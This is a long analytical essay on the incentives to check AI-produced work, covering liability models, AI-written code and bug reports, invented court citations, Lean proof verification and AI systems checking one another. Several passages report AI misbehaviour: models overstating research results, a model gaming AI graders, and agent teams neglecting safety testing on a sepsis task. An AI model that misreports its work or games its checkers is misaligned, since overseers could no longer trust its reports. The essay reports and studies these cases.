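De Chiara and colleagues assume that both parties can pay for any harm they cause, and acknowledge that the best rule could change if one of them could not. In the worked example, a judgment-proof operator that can pay at most 50 behaves as if it bore half the harm, so it does not buy the check, which costs 3. The check is worthwhile only for an operator that can pay at least 77.5.

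Limited liability can also make developers too willing to release risky systems. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer whose system could harm the whole population. The developer can release it to everyone immediately or test it on a few users first. The developer then learns how much harm the system does and decides whether to keep selling it. The model concerns harm from an AI system rather than errors in one piece of its work, but limited liability has the same effect.

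Without regulation, the developer counts only the harm it suffers itself. Let *u* be the benefit of the system and *σ*² the expected harm to each household, both adjusted for the number of users. The developer tests first only if *σ*² is greater than *u*. With *N* households and the developer, testing first is best for society whenever *σ*² is greater than *u*/(*N* + 1). In a country with a million households, the expected harm must therefore be about a million times higher for the developer to test than for testing to be best for society.

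If the developer must pay for all the harm, it makes the decisions that are best for society. Suppose immediate release would bring in $10 million, with a 10% chance of causing $200 million in harm. The expected harm is $20 million, so the developer should test first, and it does if it is fully liable. But if the law cannot make it pay more than its $10 million in revenue, it expects to pay only $1 million and releases the system immediately.

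After the first period, the developer knows how much harm the system does. If that harm exceeds its revenue, continuing would earn it nothing, so it withdraws the system. The cap therefore matters only while the harm is uncertain. But by the time the developer withdraws the system, the public has suffered the first period's harm, and the developer did not pay for most of it.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that compulsory testing combined with capped liability comes close to the best outcome when tests are cheap, although it delays some systems that would have been safe to release immediately. Under this policy, the developer also chooses the right level of novelty, provided that a test is worthwhile. Without regulation, the developer may even build a system that is less novel than would be best. A regulator that tests systems and withdraws harmful ones can let developers try more ambitious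 designs.

The 2026 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles) is less favourable to liability. Some uncertainty about the harm remains after the first period in this version, so capped liability leads to poor decisions in both periods.

Even unlimited liability fails if developers are too optimistic about the risk. Suppose the developer in the example believes the chance of $200 million in harm is 1%, when it is actually 10%. It expects to pay $2 million in damages, so it releases the system to earn $10 million, even though the expected harm is $20 million. A tax that corrected for this optimism would have to depend on the developer's beliefs, and the developer could avoid some of the tax by pretending to be more worried than it was.

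Guerreiro and colleagues therefore prefer compulsory testing, after which a regulator decides whether to allow wider release. This result depends on judging the outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If developers understand the risks better than the regulator and can pay for the harm, liability may work better, because a regulator could block useful systems that a well-informed developer would rightly release.

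### When customers do not recognise reliable AI

The models so far focus mainly on harm to third parties, but customers may also receive unreliable AI because they cannot recognise a better product. Zhang and colleagues model two competing AI providers, each of which can offer a cheap system or a more reliable one that is slower and more expensive. A reliable system can carry a truthful certificate of reliability, but only some customers understand it.

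Suppose greater reliability is worth $10 to each customer, but the reliable system is slower, which costs the customer $1, and it costs the provider $3 more to run. Each customer who uses it adds $6 to the total benefit, before development costs. But if only 30% of customers understand the certificate, customers will on average pay only $2 more for the reliable system. That doesn't cover the extra $3 running cost, so a provider will earn less by offering it than by offering the cheaper system.

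Both providers may therefore sell unreliable systems even though society would be better off if one of them sold a reliable one. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. In the example, teaching more customers to understand the certificate could solve the problem. If half of them understood it, they would pay $4 more on average, which is more than the extra running cost of $3.

Liability could also help, even if customers learned nothing new. If liability for errors added $2 per customer to the cost of selling the unreliable system, the reliable one would cost only $1 more to sell. The $2 customers would pay would cover that difference, but the provider would still need to recover its development costs. In the model, higher liability never makes the trap worse.

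But customers who cannot judge reliability may also fail to notice that they have a claim. Zhang and colleagues expect liability to be most useful where errors cause large losses that are easy to trace.

### What nobody has tested

None of these papers tests its model against data. Catalini and colleagues do not measure what share of the harm falls on firms or how much firms learn from one another's checking. De Chiara and colleagues use invented figures to illustrate their results. Neither version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* estimates how often a cap on liability leads developers to release harmful systems. Zhang and colleagues do not measure how many customers understand AI certificates.

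The models' predictions also differ, and researchers could compare them with what firms do. If a firm's share of the harm rises from 30% to 60%, the quadratic version of the formula in Catalini and colleagues predicts twice as much checking. The operator in the worked example still does no checking, because a check costing 3 is worth only 1.6 to it. A small rise in liability could therefore have a useful effect or none, depending on whether firms can buy checking in small amounts.

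A change in who pays for harm, like those in payment fraud, would allow such a comparison. Researchers would need to measure the AI's accuracy over the same period, because firms may also check less when the AI improves. They would also need to ask firms how accurate they thought it was. In the worked example, an operator who believes the AI is 90% accurate when it is really 80% accurate values a check at 2.4 instead of 4.8, so it will not pay 3 for the check even if it bears all the harm.

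## How much AI-produced work goes out unchecked today?

Nobody has measured how much AI-produced work goes out unchecked, but partial figures exist for software, court filings and research. In 2025, most AI-written changes to popular open-source programs had no recorded review. Within the same projects, though, people took part in reviewing AI-written changes about as often as human-written ones. Courts around the world have dealt with AI-invented material, mostly fake citations, in more than 2,200 cases.

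The people who skipped the check paid for some of these errors. Judges, opponents, clients and open-source developers paid for others.

### Who reviews AI-written code

Programmers usually propose a change to an open-source project through a pull request, which lets others comment on the change before someone merges it into the program. AI coding agents now open pull requests too. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 of them and compared some with human-written pull requests in the same projects:

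| | AI-written, all projects | AI-written, projects with both kinds | Human-written, projects with both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Only AI tools commented | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| A person took part | 16% | 30% | 31% |

In projects with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing about 30% of each kind, although the first column suggests that they rarely look at AI-written code. Many human-written changes also had no recorded review.

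In the remaining projects, about 74% of the AI-written pull requests had no recorded review. Duma and colleagues point out that a pull request with no recorded review may still have been checked. Some of those projects probably have only one or two developers, who may read an agent's work and merge it without leaving a comment.

In the projects that had both AI-written and human-written changes, about a quarter of the human comments on the AI-written ones were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed test. Not counting these and other commands to automated systems, there were 0.43 human comments per AI-written change and 0.74 per human-written change. People may be reviewing AI code less thoroughly, but the AI-written changes may also have been smaller or simpler, and Duma and colleagues did not adjust for that.

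People seem to need more time to review AI-written code than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review when the code was AI-written. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) links AI contributions to more pressure on open-source reviewers. Many projects have responded with rules that allow AI help but require contributors to disclose it and take responsibility for the result.

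Reviewers also reject AI-written code more often than human-written code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research in which projects accepted a smaller share of pull requests from AI agents than from humans. Developers had a smaller share of their pull requests accepted when they used Claude Code than when they wrote the code themselves. At least some projects, then, are checking AI code before they merge it.

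### How often AI-written code has flaws

Estimates of the flaw rate depend heavily on which code the researchers chose. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites Veracode's finding that 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests. Veracode sells code checking, so it benefits when customers worry about insecure code. It gave the models tasks in which a known type of security flaw was possible, so the rate for ordinary code is probably lower.

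In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) scanned 7,703 public files that named an AI tool as their source and found a recognisable security flaw in 12.1% of them. Most of the files came from ChatGPT. A scan of this kind would miss faults that break a business rule, as the one in the billing program did. Neither figure shows whether human programmers would have done better.

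*Who Finishes the Job* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) compared how often AI-written and human-written pull requests needed a bug fix within 30 days of being merged. In the first half of 2025, 3.7% of AI-written pull requests and 2.3% of human-written ones needed one. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for AI-written code, with a plausible range of 1.10 to 2.39.

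These rates include only faults that someone noticed and fixed within a month. The true gap is larger than the measured one if developers check AI-written code less closely after merging it, and smaller if they check it more closely. The agents were also much weaker than those available in late 2026.

The same AI agent that had made the original change wrote about 70% of the fixes, and people wrote 27%. Most fixes may therefore have cost the projects little. Users' losses before the fixes are unknown.

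METR, an AI-evaluation group, found in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a standard set of tests. The agents that wrote them dated from mid-2024 to late 2025.

Newer models still fall short of maintainers' standards on difficult tasks. Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent, asked more than 20 open-source developers to define what they would merge into their own projects. *Introducing FrontierCode* lists correctness, good tests, sticking to the task and following the project's style among the criteria. Cognition released version 2.0 of the benchmark in October 2026. In a comparison that Anthropic published in November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on it, 49.1%. A change can fail this standard without containing an error, because maintainers also reject correct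 code that is hard to maintain.

Weak review may let flaws reach more people. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), which covers the top 1,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, found that flaws introduced by AI lasted longer and spread to more files and projects where review was shallow. Users of those other projects bear a risk that the original developers did not take into account. But projects with shallow review may also have too few people to fix flaws, which would make them last longer even if review had no effect.

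None of these studies measures the harm that faults cause, so none shows whether developers check too little. Suppose a careful human review costs $50 per change and would catch 60% of the faults behind the 3.7% of AI-written changes that needed a fix. Reviewing 1,000 changes would cost $50,000 and prevent about 22 faults. That is worthwhile if the average fault costs society more than about $2,300, which is likely for a payments program but unlikely for a hobby project.

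### AI-written bug reports

Someone who sends out unchecked AI work can leave the recipient to check it. The developers of cURL, the data-transfer tool, used to pay rewards for reports of security flaws. In 2025, they received a growing number of AI-written reports about flaws that did not exist.

Suppose a reward is $1,000 and 2% of unchecked AI-written reports earn it. Each report then earns the sender $20 on average and takes a few minutes to produce, but a maintainer may need an hour to show that it is wrong. Checking the reports first would not earn the sender any more money. This is an externality because nearly all the burden of false reports falls on the maintainers.

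cURL first tried to discourage these reports without ending the rewards. According to LWN, a news site about open-source software, the project asked people to declare whether they had used AI. They stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Anyone whom cURL banned could open a new account the next day. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

By April the junk reports had almost disappeared. Daniel Stenberg, cURL's lead developer, reports in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that cURL was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, and that 15% to 16% of them described real security flaws. That share was at least as high as in 2024, before AI-written reports became common. He says nearly all the new reports still involved AI. Ending the rewards may have driven away people who sent junk, but AI models were also getting better at finding flaws.

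Accurate reports still take time to handle. By May, cURL was receiving four to five times as many as in 2024, and Stenberg was working more than his usual 50 hours a week. In October, about ten a day arrived for several days. cURL then decided to handle less serious flaws in public so that more people could help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws.

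In November, at cURL's request, Anthropic scanned the program and reported 45 security vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes how the maintainers sorted them:

| The maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Security flaw, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Following the advice in the last of these would have created the flaw it described. But 41 of the 45 reports described a real problem, and fixing those problems improves cURL for its users. Most companies that rely on cURL do not pay for its upkeep, so the maintainers' heavy workload now results mainly from free riding. The AI-written junk of 2025 is much better evidence that senders checked too little.

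AI-written pull requests may now be creating a similar problem. In *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (2026) suspects that some contributors do not understand the changes their AI agents have written. cURL now limits each contributor to two open pull requests, whether or not they use AI.

### Invented citations in court

In 2023 a US judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It had about 712 entries at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

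*Commit or Abstain* (Demir, 2026) reports that the total had reached 2,203 decisions by October 2026, including 1,264 from that year. The other 939 were from earlier years, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older decisions during 2026. Later additions will probably raise the 2026 count too.

In 933 of the cases, someone cited a real decision for a point it did not support. These errors are harder to spot than invented decisions because the cited decision exists, and someone has to read it to find the error.

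Most of the people in the database had no lawyer. Vaquill, a legal-data company, counted 885 US cases involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and 2026 already had 361 by early October.

Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had recorded 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the UK by October. In a £16 million High Court dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had made up, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

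These counts do not show how often people file unchecked AI-written documents. Charlotin includes only cases in which a court discussed the AI use, and judges may be noticing more fake citations because they now look for them. Each side in a court case also gains by finding the other's mistakes, so courts are more likely than most readers to discover errors, and unchecked work elsewhere probably goes unnoticed more often.

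Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations*, gave eight versions of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents and measured the share of citations that did not exist or had the wrong case name. The share was around 25% for early versions and fell to 1.2% in mid-2024, but it was 6.6% for GPT-5.1, the newest version they tested. Later models may do better.

Even a low error rate can leave many documents with a bad citation. If errors were independent, a document with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one at the 1.2% rate, and a 74% chance at the 6.6% rate. Liu and colleagues also found that newer versions included more citations per document, which gives the lawyer more to check.

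### Have penalties made lawyers check?

The *Mata* penalty was a warning to other lawyers, but Rodriguez (2026) points out that federal courts have since seen many more fake citations from lawyers. Penalties could still have had some effect, because lawyers use AI far more than they did in 2023, and the number of cases could rise even if each lawyer checked more carefully. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* notes that the US has no central record of these penalties, which makes their effect hard to study.

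Most penalties have been small. Vaquill found a recorded payment in 158 of the 587 cases involving US lawyers, and the median payment was $3,000. Courts imposed a professional sanction, such as a suspension, in 116. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* puts US penalties in the first quarter of 2026 at $145,000. In the same quarter, more than 220 cases reached federal courts, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*.

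If both figures cover the same cases, the average penalty was about $660 per case. Checking a brief for two hours costs $600 if the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. A lawyer who considered only the fine would have little reason to check, even if the court was sure to catch every fake citation. But a lawyer may also lose clients, face suspension or have to pay the other side's costs.

A few lawyers have paid far more than checking would have cost. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a court in Oregon ordered two lawyers to pay $110,204. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions* says that $15,500 of this was a penalty and the rest covered the other side's fees. For these lawyers, skipping the check was probably a misjudgement. Their client also suffered, because the court dismissed the claims.

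*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that lawyers in early cases said they had not known AI could make things up, or had thought it worked like a legal database. That excuse is less convincing now. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who had to pay $2,500 for using quotations that did not exist, although he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. When he learned of the error, he removed the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the cases in place.

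Other lawyers told courts that they had not had time to check. They may have misjudged the risk, or they may have expected others to bear most of the harm from a mistake. Liu and colleagues point out that when the person filing a document does not check it, opposing lawyers, court clerks and judges have to do so.

Courts can pass some of that cost back to the careless lawyer. In October 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Such an order makes the careless lawyer bear a larger share of the harm, but it does not repay the judge's time or compensate other people whose cases had to wait.

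Courts have also begun to penalise lawyers who fail to notice an opponent's fake citations. ABA Journal's *Artificial Intelligence & Robotics* describes a California dispute over a pet dog in which one side's lawyer cited two invented cases. The opposing lawyer replied without pointing this out, and the trial court missed the fake citations too. Penalising the recipient may catch more errors, but it also makes the recipient do the checking that the sender should have done.

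People without lawyers are harder to deter. Many cannot afford the commercial databases that lawyers use to check citations, and some misjudge the risk because they do not know that AI invents cases. In late April 2026, most of those without lawyers in Charlotin's database received only a warning. Their mistakes still take up courts' and opponents' time, which is an externality.

### Consultancy reports and office work

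No opposing lawyer checks a consultancy report for mistakes. In 2025 the Australian government published a report on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. It had paid Deloitte about A$440,000 for the work. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

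Deloitte corrected the report that October, disclosed that it had used an AI model and agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. The government said the report's main findings and recommendations had not changed. Given the refund and the bad publicity, skipping the check was probably a misjudgement. But Deloitte would have kept the whole fee if Rudge, who was neither the client nor the author, had not happened to read the references.

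Within a company, a colleague often has to deal with poor AI work. In September 2025 BetterUp, which sells workplace coaching, and researchers at Stanford University published a survey of 1,150 US office workers. About 40% had received AI-made work in the previous month that looked finished but was of little use. They said each instance took almost two hours to deal with.

An employee who saves half an hour by sending an unchecked report may therefore take up two hours of a colleague's time. The employer pays for both people's time, so it has a reason to stop this if its managers notice. The survey relied on people's opinions of their colleagues' work and had no question about how much time good AI work had saved. BetterUp may also benefit from drawing attention to the problem.

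### Research reports

AI systems can overstate the results of research they carry out. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent an AI training method that would match a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated what they had done. Epoch AI compared the claims with the experiments, so nobody relied on the errors.

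In another test, reported in MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), AI agents worked on research questions whose answers human researchers had found but not yet published. Those researchers then graded the agents' papers and rejected them. This check was unusually thorough because the reviewers already knew the answers, an advantage ordinary reviewers would not have.

Some errors do reach published papers. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-written text, reported 100 invented citations in 51 of the 4,841 papers (about 1%) that NeurIPS, a major AI conference, had accepted for its 2025 meeting. An invented citation means that neither the authors nor the reviewers looked up that reference, though the paper's results may still be correct. Part of the harm falls on readers, who waste time if they try to find the source.

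### Do people check less when AI is usually right?

In De Chiara and colleagues' model, an operator stops checking once the AI is accurate enough, and sometimes stops too soon. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested something similar in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) by giving 181 recruiters AI recommendations of different quality while they assessed 44 job applications.

Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the applications and followed its recommendations more often. Their assessments were less accurate than those of recruiters with the worse AI, because the better recommendations did not make up for their reduced effort.

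Experts also follow bad advice. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast X-rays with suggested classifications that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but some later ones were wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

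People may therefore miss more of the remaining errors as AI improves. Neither experiment shows whether participants trusted the AI too much or were saving themselves effort, since a mistake in an experiment has little consequence for the participant. The experiments also don't show how much checking would have been best. Dell'Acqua's recruiters made worse assessments with the better AI, but an employer with thousands of applications might still think the time saved was worth it.

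## Where does the comparison with software security break down?

The comparison works best for AI-produced work that one firm sells and other people depend on, such as the billing program. It is weaker when a firm uses the work only internally or when a computer can verify that the work is correct. For work that depends on judgement, AI may make checking harder than it was for software.

### When the firm bears its own losses

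Many errors in AI-produced work hurt the firm that uses it. If a shop relies on an AI sales forecast and orders too much stock, it pays for the unsold goods. It bears nearly all the harm, so it has about as much reason to check the forecast as society does. By contrast, a company that loses other people's data may bear only a small part of the harm.

Firms also answer for many errors that hurt their customers. *The Missing Layer*, an essay that calls for independent checks on AI, argues that a customer harmed by an AI error sues the company whose name is on the product, not the company that built the model. Some of these companies check carefully. Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, uses AI models to evaluate the output of its clinical tools, requires staff to sign off and measures error rates. But companies that discuss their checks publicly are probably more careful than most.

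A firm can miss an error even when it bears the loss. Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, distinguishes errors that cost only the owner from errors that make the owner liable to others. His example of the first kind is the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft that NASA lost at a cost of $327.6 million. NASA missed the fault despite having a strong incentive to find it.

A firm also has to notice its losses before it can respond to them. The shop will see the unsold stock if the forecast was too high, but if it was too low, the shop will see only empty shelves and may never work out how much more it could have sold.

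### Errors without an attacker

A security flaw can do more harm than an ordinary error because attackers look for it and choose when to exploit it. Suppose a fault in a billing program affects one payment in a million, and each failure costs $500. A supplier that handles 10,000 payments a day will have a failure about once every 100 days, which costs about $1,800 a year. An attacker who could trigger the fault at will might cause 10,000 failures in a day, at a cost of $5 million.

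Attacks often reveal the flaw because criminals who want a ransom have to contact the victim, but an ordinary error can go unnoticed for years. A program that overcharges 1% of 10,000 monthly bills by $20 costs customers $2,000 a month. They lose $6,000 if someone notices after three months and $120,000 if it takes five years.

Security economists mostly studied known flaws, which companies only had to repair. A firm usually doesn't know whether a piece of AI-produced work contains an error, so it has to pay for a check that may find nothing. This difference limits what the evidence on slow patching can show about AI.

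In one respect, checking for ordinary errors pays better than security does. When chip cards and refund rules made some kinds of fraud harder, some criminals seem to have moved online or abroad. Removing half of a firm's billing errors doesn't cause new ones elsewhere, so the firm keeps the whole benefit.

AI can blur the distinction between errors and attacks. Attackers search AI-written code for security flaws, but an AI system can also produce work that exploits weaknesses in whatever checks it. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's judgement, not a measurement, but if he is right, a good grade from an AI checker is weaker evidence that the work is good.

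### Does an externality prove market failure?

Dourado (2012) argues in *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?* that the market for cybersecurity has not failed. His paper for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, defines a market failure as a trade that would benefit someone and harm nobody, yet does not happen. Harm to a third party does not prove that such a trade exists. If A gains $10 from something that costs B $5, stopping A would leave the two of them worse off in total.

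When a harm is larger than the gain from causing it, the people involved may bargain to prevent it, as the economist Ronald Coase argued. Suppose a rancher's cattle trample a farmer's crops, and the damage exceeds the cost of a fence. The rancher will build the fence if he owes the farmer damages, and otherwise the farmer will pay for it. Steven Cheung talked to beekeepers and apple growers and found that the growers routinely paid for pollination. Economists had assumed they didn't, and had cited the case as a market failure for 20 years.

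Bargaining can be impractical when many people are involved, but Dourado describes other solutions. A bar owner can decide whether customers may smoke, and has a reason to choose the rule customers will pay most for. People who deal with each other repeatedly can also enforce informal rules. Security staff at internet providers, for example, used personal contacts to get other providers to act against abuse on their networks.

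Dourado's last argument is that an externality may not affect the decision that matters. In the case of the billing program, a firm that bears 70% of the harm will buy the tests, because they cost an extra $20,000 and save it $21,000. Households still bear part of the remaining $10,000 of expected harm, which is an externality. But the next precaution, formal proof, would cost another $70,000 and prevent only $8,000 of harm, so it isn't worth buying and the market has not failed.

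A firm that bears 20% of the harm saves only $6,000 from the same tests, so it does not buy them, although they would prevent $30,000 of harm. The argument therefore depends on what share of the harm the firm bears, which nobody has measured for AI-produced work.

Dourado also challenges supporters of regulation to name worthwhile precautions that firms neglect. He thinks firms will take obvious steps, such as updating server software, simply to protect their assets. Later evidence contradicts this. More than half of the US organisations that Murciano-Goroff and colleagues tracked had not updated their server software, although some of the updates may not have been worth making. Dourado suspects that ignorance limits security more than incentives do.

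Healey, Kaplan and McNeill (2025), in *Understanding Cyber Market Failures*, describe problems that bargaining could hardly have solved. A ransomware attack in 2021 shut down the operations of Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, and led to emergency declarations in 17 states. The millions of people affected could not have negotiated with the company beforehand about its security. Dourado suggests that customers who care about security can choose companies that promise it, but Healey and colleagues reply that even a professional head of security cannot easily tell whether a product is secure. They concede that most of the evidence for market failure is anecdotal, and they want regulators to show that a failure exists before making rules.

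The billing case resembles the pipeline case more than the cattle case. The households do not know that the software firm exists, so they cannot pay it to run tests. Informal rules also work only among people who expect to meet again, and cURL could not rely on such rules because anyone it banned could open a new account.

AI might strengthen Dourado's case by making it cheap enough for the electricity supplier to produce its own billing program. The firm that knows the tariff rules would then also make the program. But the supplier would still not bear the households' losses.

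Dourado is right that an externality alone does not establish a market failure, and that there must also be a worthwhile check that people skip. Looking up the cases cited in a court filing is probably the clearest example, since it takes the lawyer only a few minutes per case and saves everyone else from having to do it.

### What a computer can check

AI also makes some checking much cheaper, so firms may do more of it without any change in the law. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 he released the proof only as code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that there was no paper.

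The proof is 17 million lines long. At ten seconds a line and 2,000 hours a year, a person would need more than 23 years to read it. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day in its blog post *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The community had to establish that the hypothesis was stated correctly, that the code compiled, that it proved exactly that statement, and that every step was valid. Computers did most of this work. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that one independent checking program accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

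This works because each step of a Lean proof has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A fairly small program can apply those rules without understanding why the proof works, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The program could have a bug itself, so people run important proofs through several checkers, hoping that no two have the same bug. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models helped cause a spike in the number of bugs found in these checkers during 2026. He responded by writing a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness, and the community used it on Alpöge's proof.

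People still had to read the statement of the theorem. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, two files contain the whole claim, and the other 175,185 support it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains that no computer can tell whether the statement's twenty or so lines mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann Hypothesis.

A tiny change in those lines can matter. The hypothesis concerns the points where a function equals zero, and Alpöge also proved a version of it for related functions. His statement covers only points whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Including points whose real part is exactly 0 would make the statement false, while leaving out too many points could let a computer accept the proof of a much weaker theorem than the one mathematicians wanted.

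Mathematicians had agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis means long before anyone proved it, and Lean's standard library already contained the statement. Most work has no such specification. Nobody has written down everything a billing program must do, and a consultancy report has no exact standard of correctness.

Some software falls in between. According to Lean's website, Amazon Web Services uses Lean to check Cedar, its language for rules about who may use which data and services. The company wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, proved security properties of the model and tested the model against the real code. Such work is easier to justify for a widely used program. A $100,000 specification costs $100 per customer if 1,000 customers share it, but the billing program has only one customer.

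Work with a single right answer can also be cheap to check without a formal proof. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right, for under $3 per problem. A physicist can therefore buy a second answer for a few dollars and look for a mistake if the two answers differ.

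Cheaper checking can make up for weak incentives. The billing firm that bears 20% of the harm would gain $6,000 from the tests. If AI cut the tests' extra cost from $20,000 to $5,000, the firm would buy them voluntarily, but at $10,000 it still would not.

AI checks don't have to be perfect to be useful. Seemann points out that programmers who read code have always missed errors, so it is fair to compare AI checks with human review. Some programmers now use several AI agents, with one writing the tests and another reviewing the code. Whether that works depends largely on whether the agents make the same mistakes.

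### When AI checks AI

Suppose each AI checker misses 10% of errors. If two checkers' mistakes are independent, the second misses 10% of what the first missed, and only 1% of errors get past both. If both miss exactly the same errors, the second checker adds nothing. In the middle row below, half of the errors that each checker misses are ones that no AI checker can see, and the rest of its mistakes are independent:

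| How the checkers' mistakes are related | Missed by one | Missed by two | Missed by three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Half from a shared blind spot | 10% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| Identical | 10% | 10% | 10% |

When checkers share a blind spot, adding more soon stops helping, however cheap they are. Extra checkers can also mislead the firm, which is why Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence. Suppose a firm has 1,000 pieces of AI-produced work, 100 of them are wrong, and each error that gets through costs it $1,000. If the firm assumes that two checkers are independent, it expects one error to remain and would pay at most $1,000 for a person to find it. In the middle row, about 5.3 errors remain on average, so a thorough human review would be worth about $5,300. If the review costs $3,000, the firm will wrongly skip it, even though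 it bears all the harm.

Shared blind spots are probably most serious where success depends on judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell good proposals for AI safety research from bad ones. Researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed disagreements with a partner and then revised their scores. The study kept 92 pairs of proposals for which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

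The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Other researchers' scores agreed with that choice an estimated 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so almost all the models could have been guessing. The researchers found the task hard too. Before they discussed the proposals, and without the filters for confidence and large gaps, their estimated agreement was only 53%.

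Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues also found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question that prompted it. If several models share that tendency, a second AI judge will often repeat the first one's mistake.

Models also struggle to do this kind of work well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

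### When agents leave the checking to each other

AI agents may also check less when they work in a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

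The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so catching 27 would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how far to sacrifice one goal for the other.

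With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so they missed about 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. A firm therefore cannot use tests of a single agent to predict how a team will behave.

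On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it was missing sick patients and try to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap across the five models. Agents in teams tended to stay within their assigned parts, even when they saw a problem that a single agent would have fixed. This explanation was much weaker for the news task, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

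Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems in the whole program. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any part of the code.

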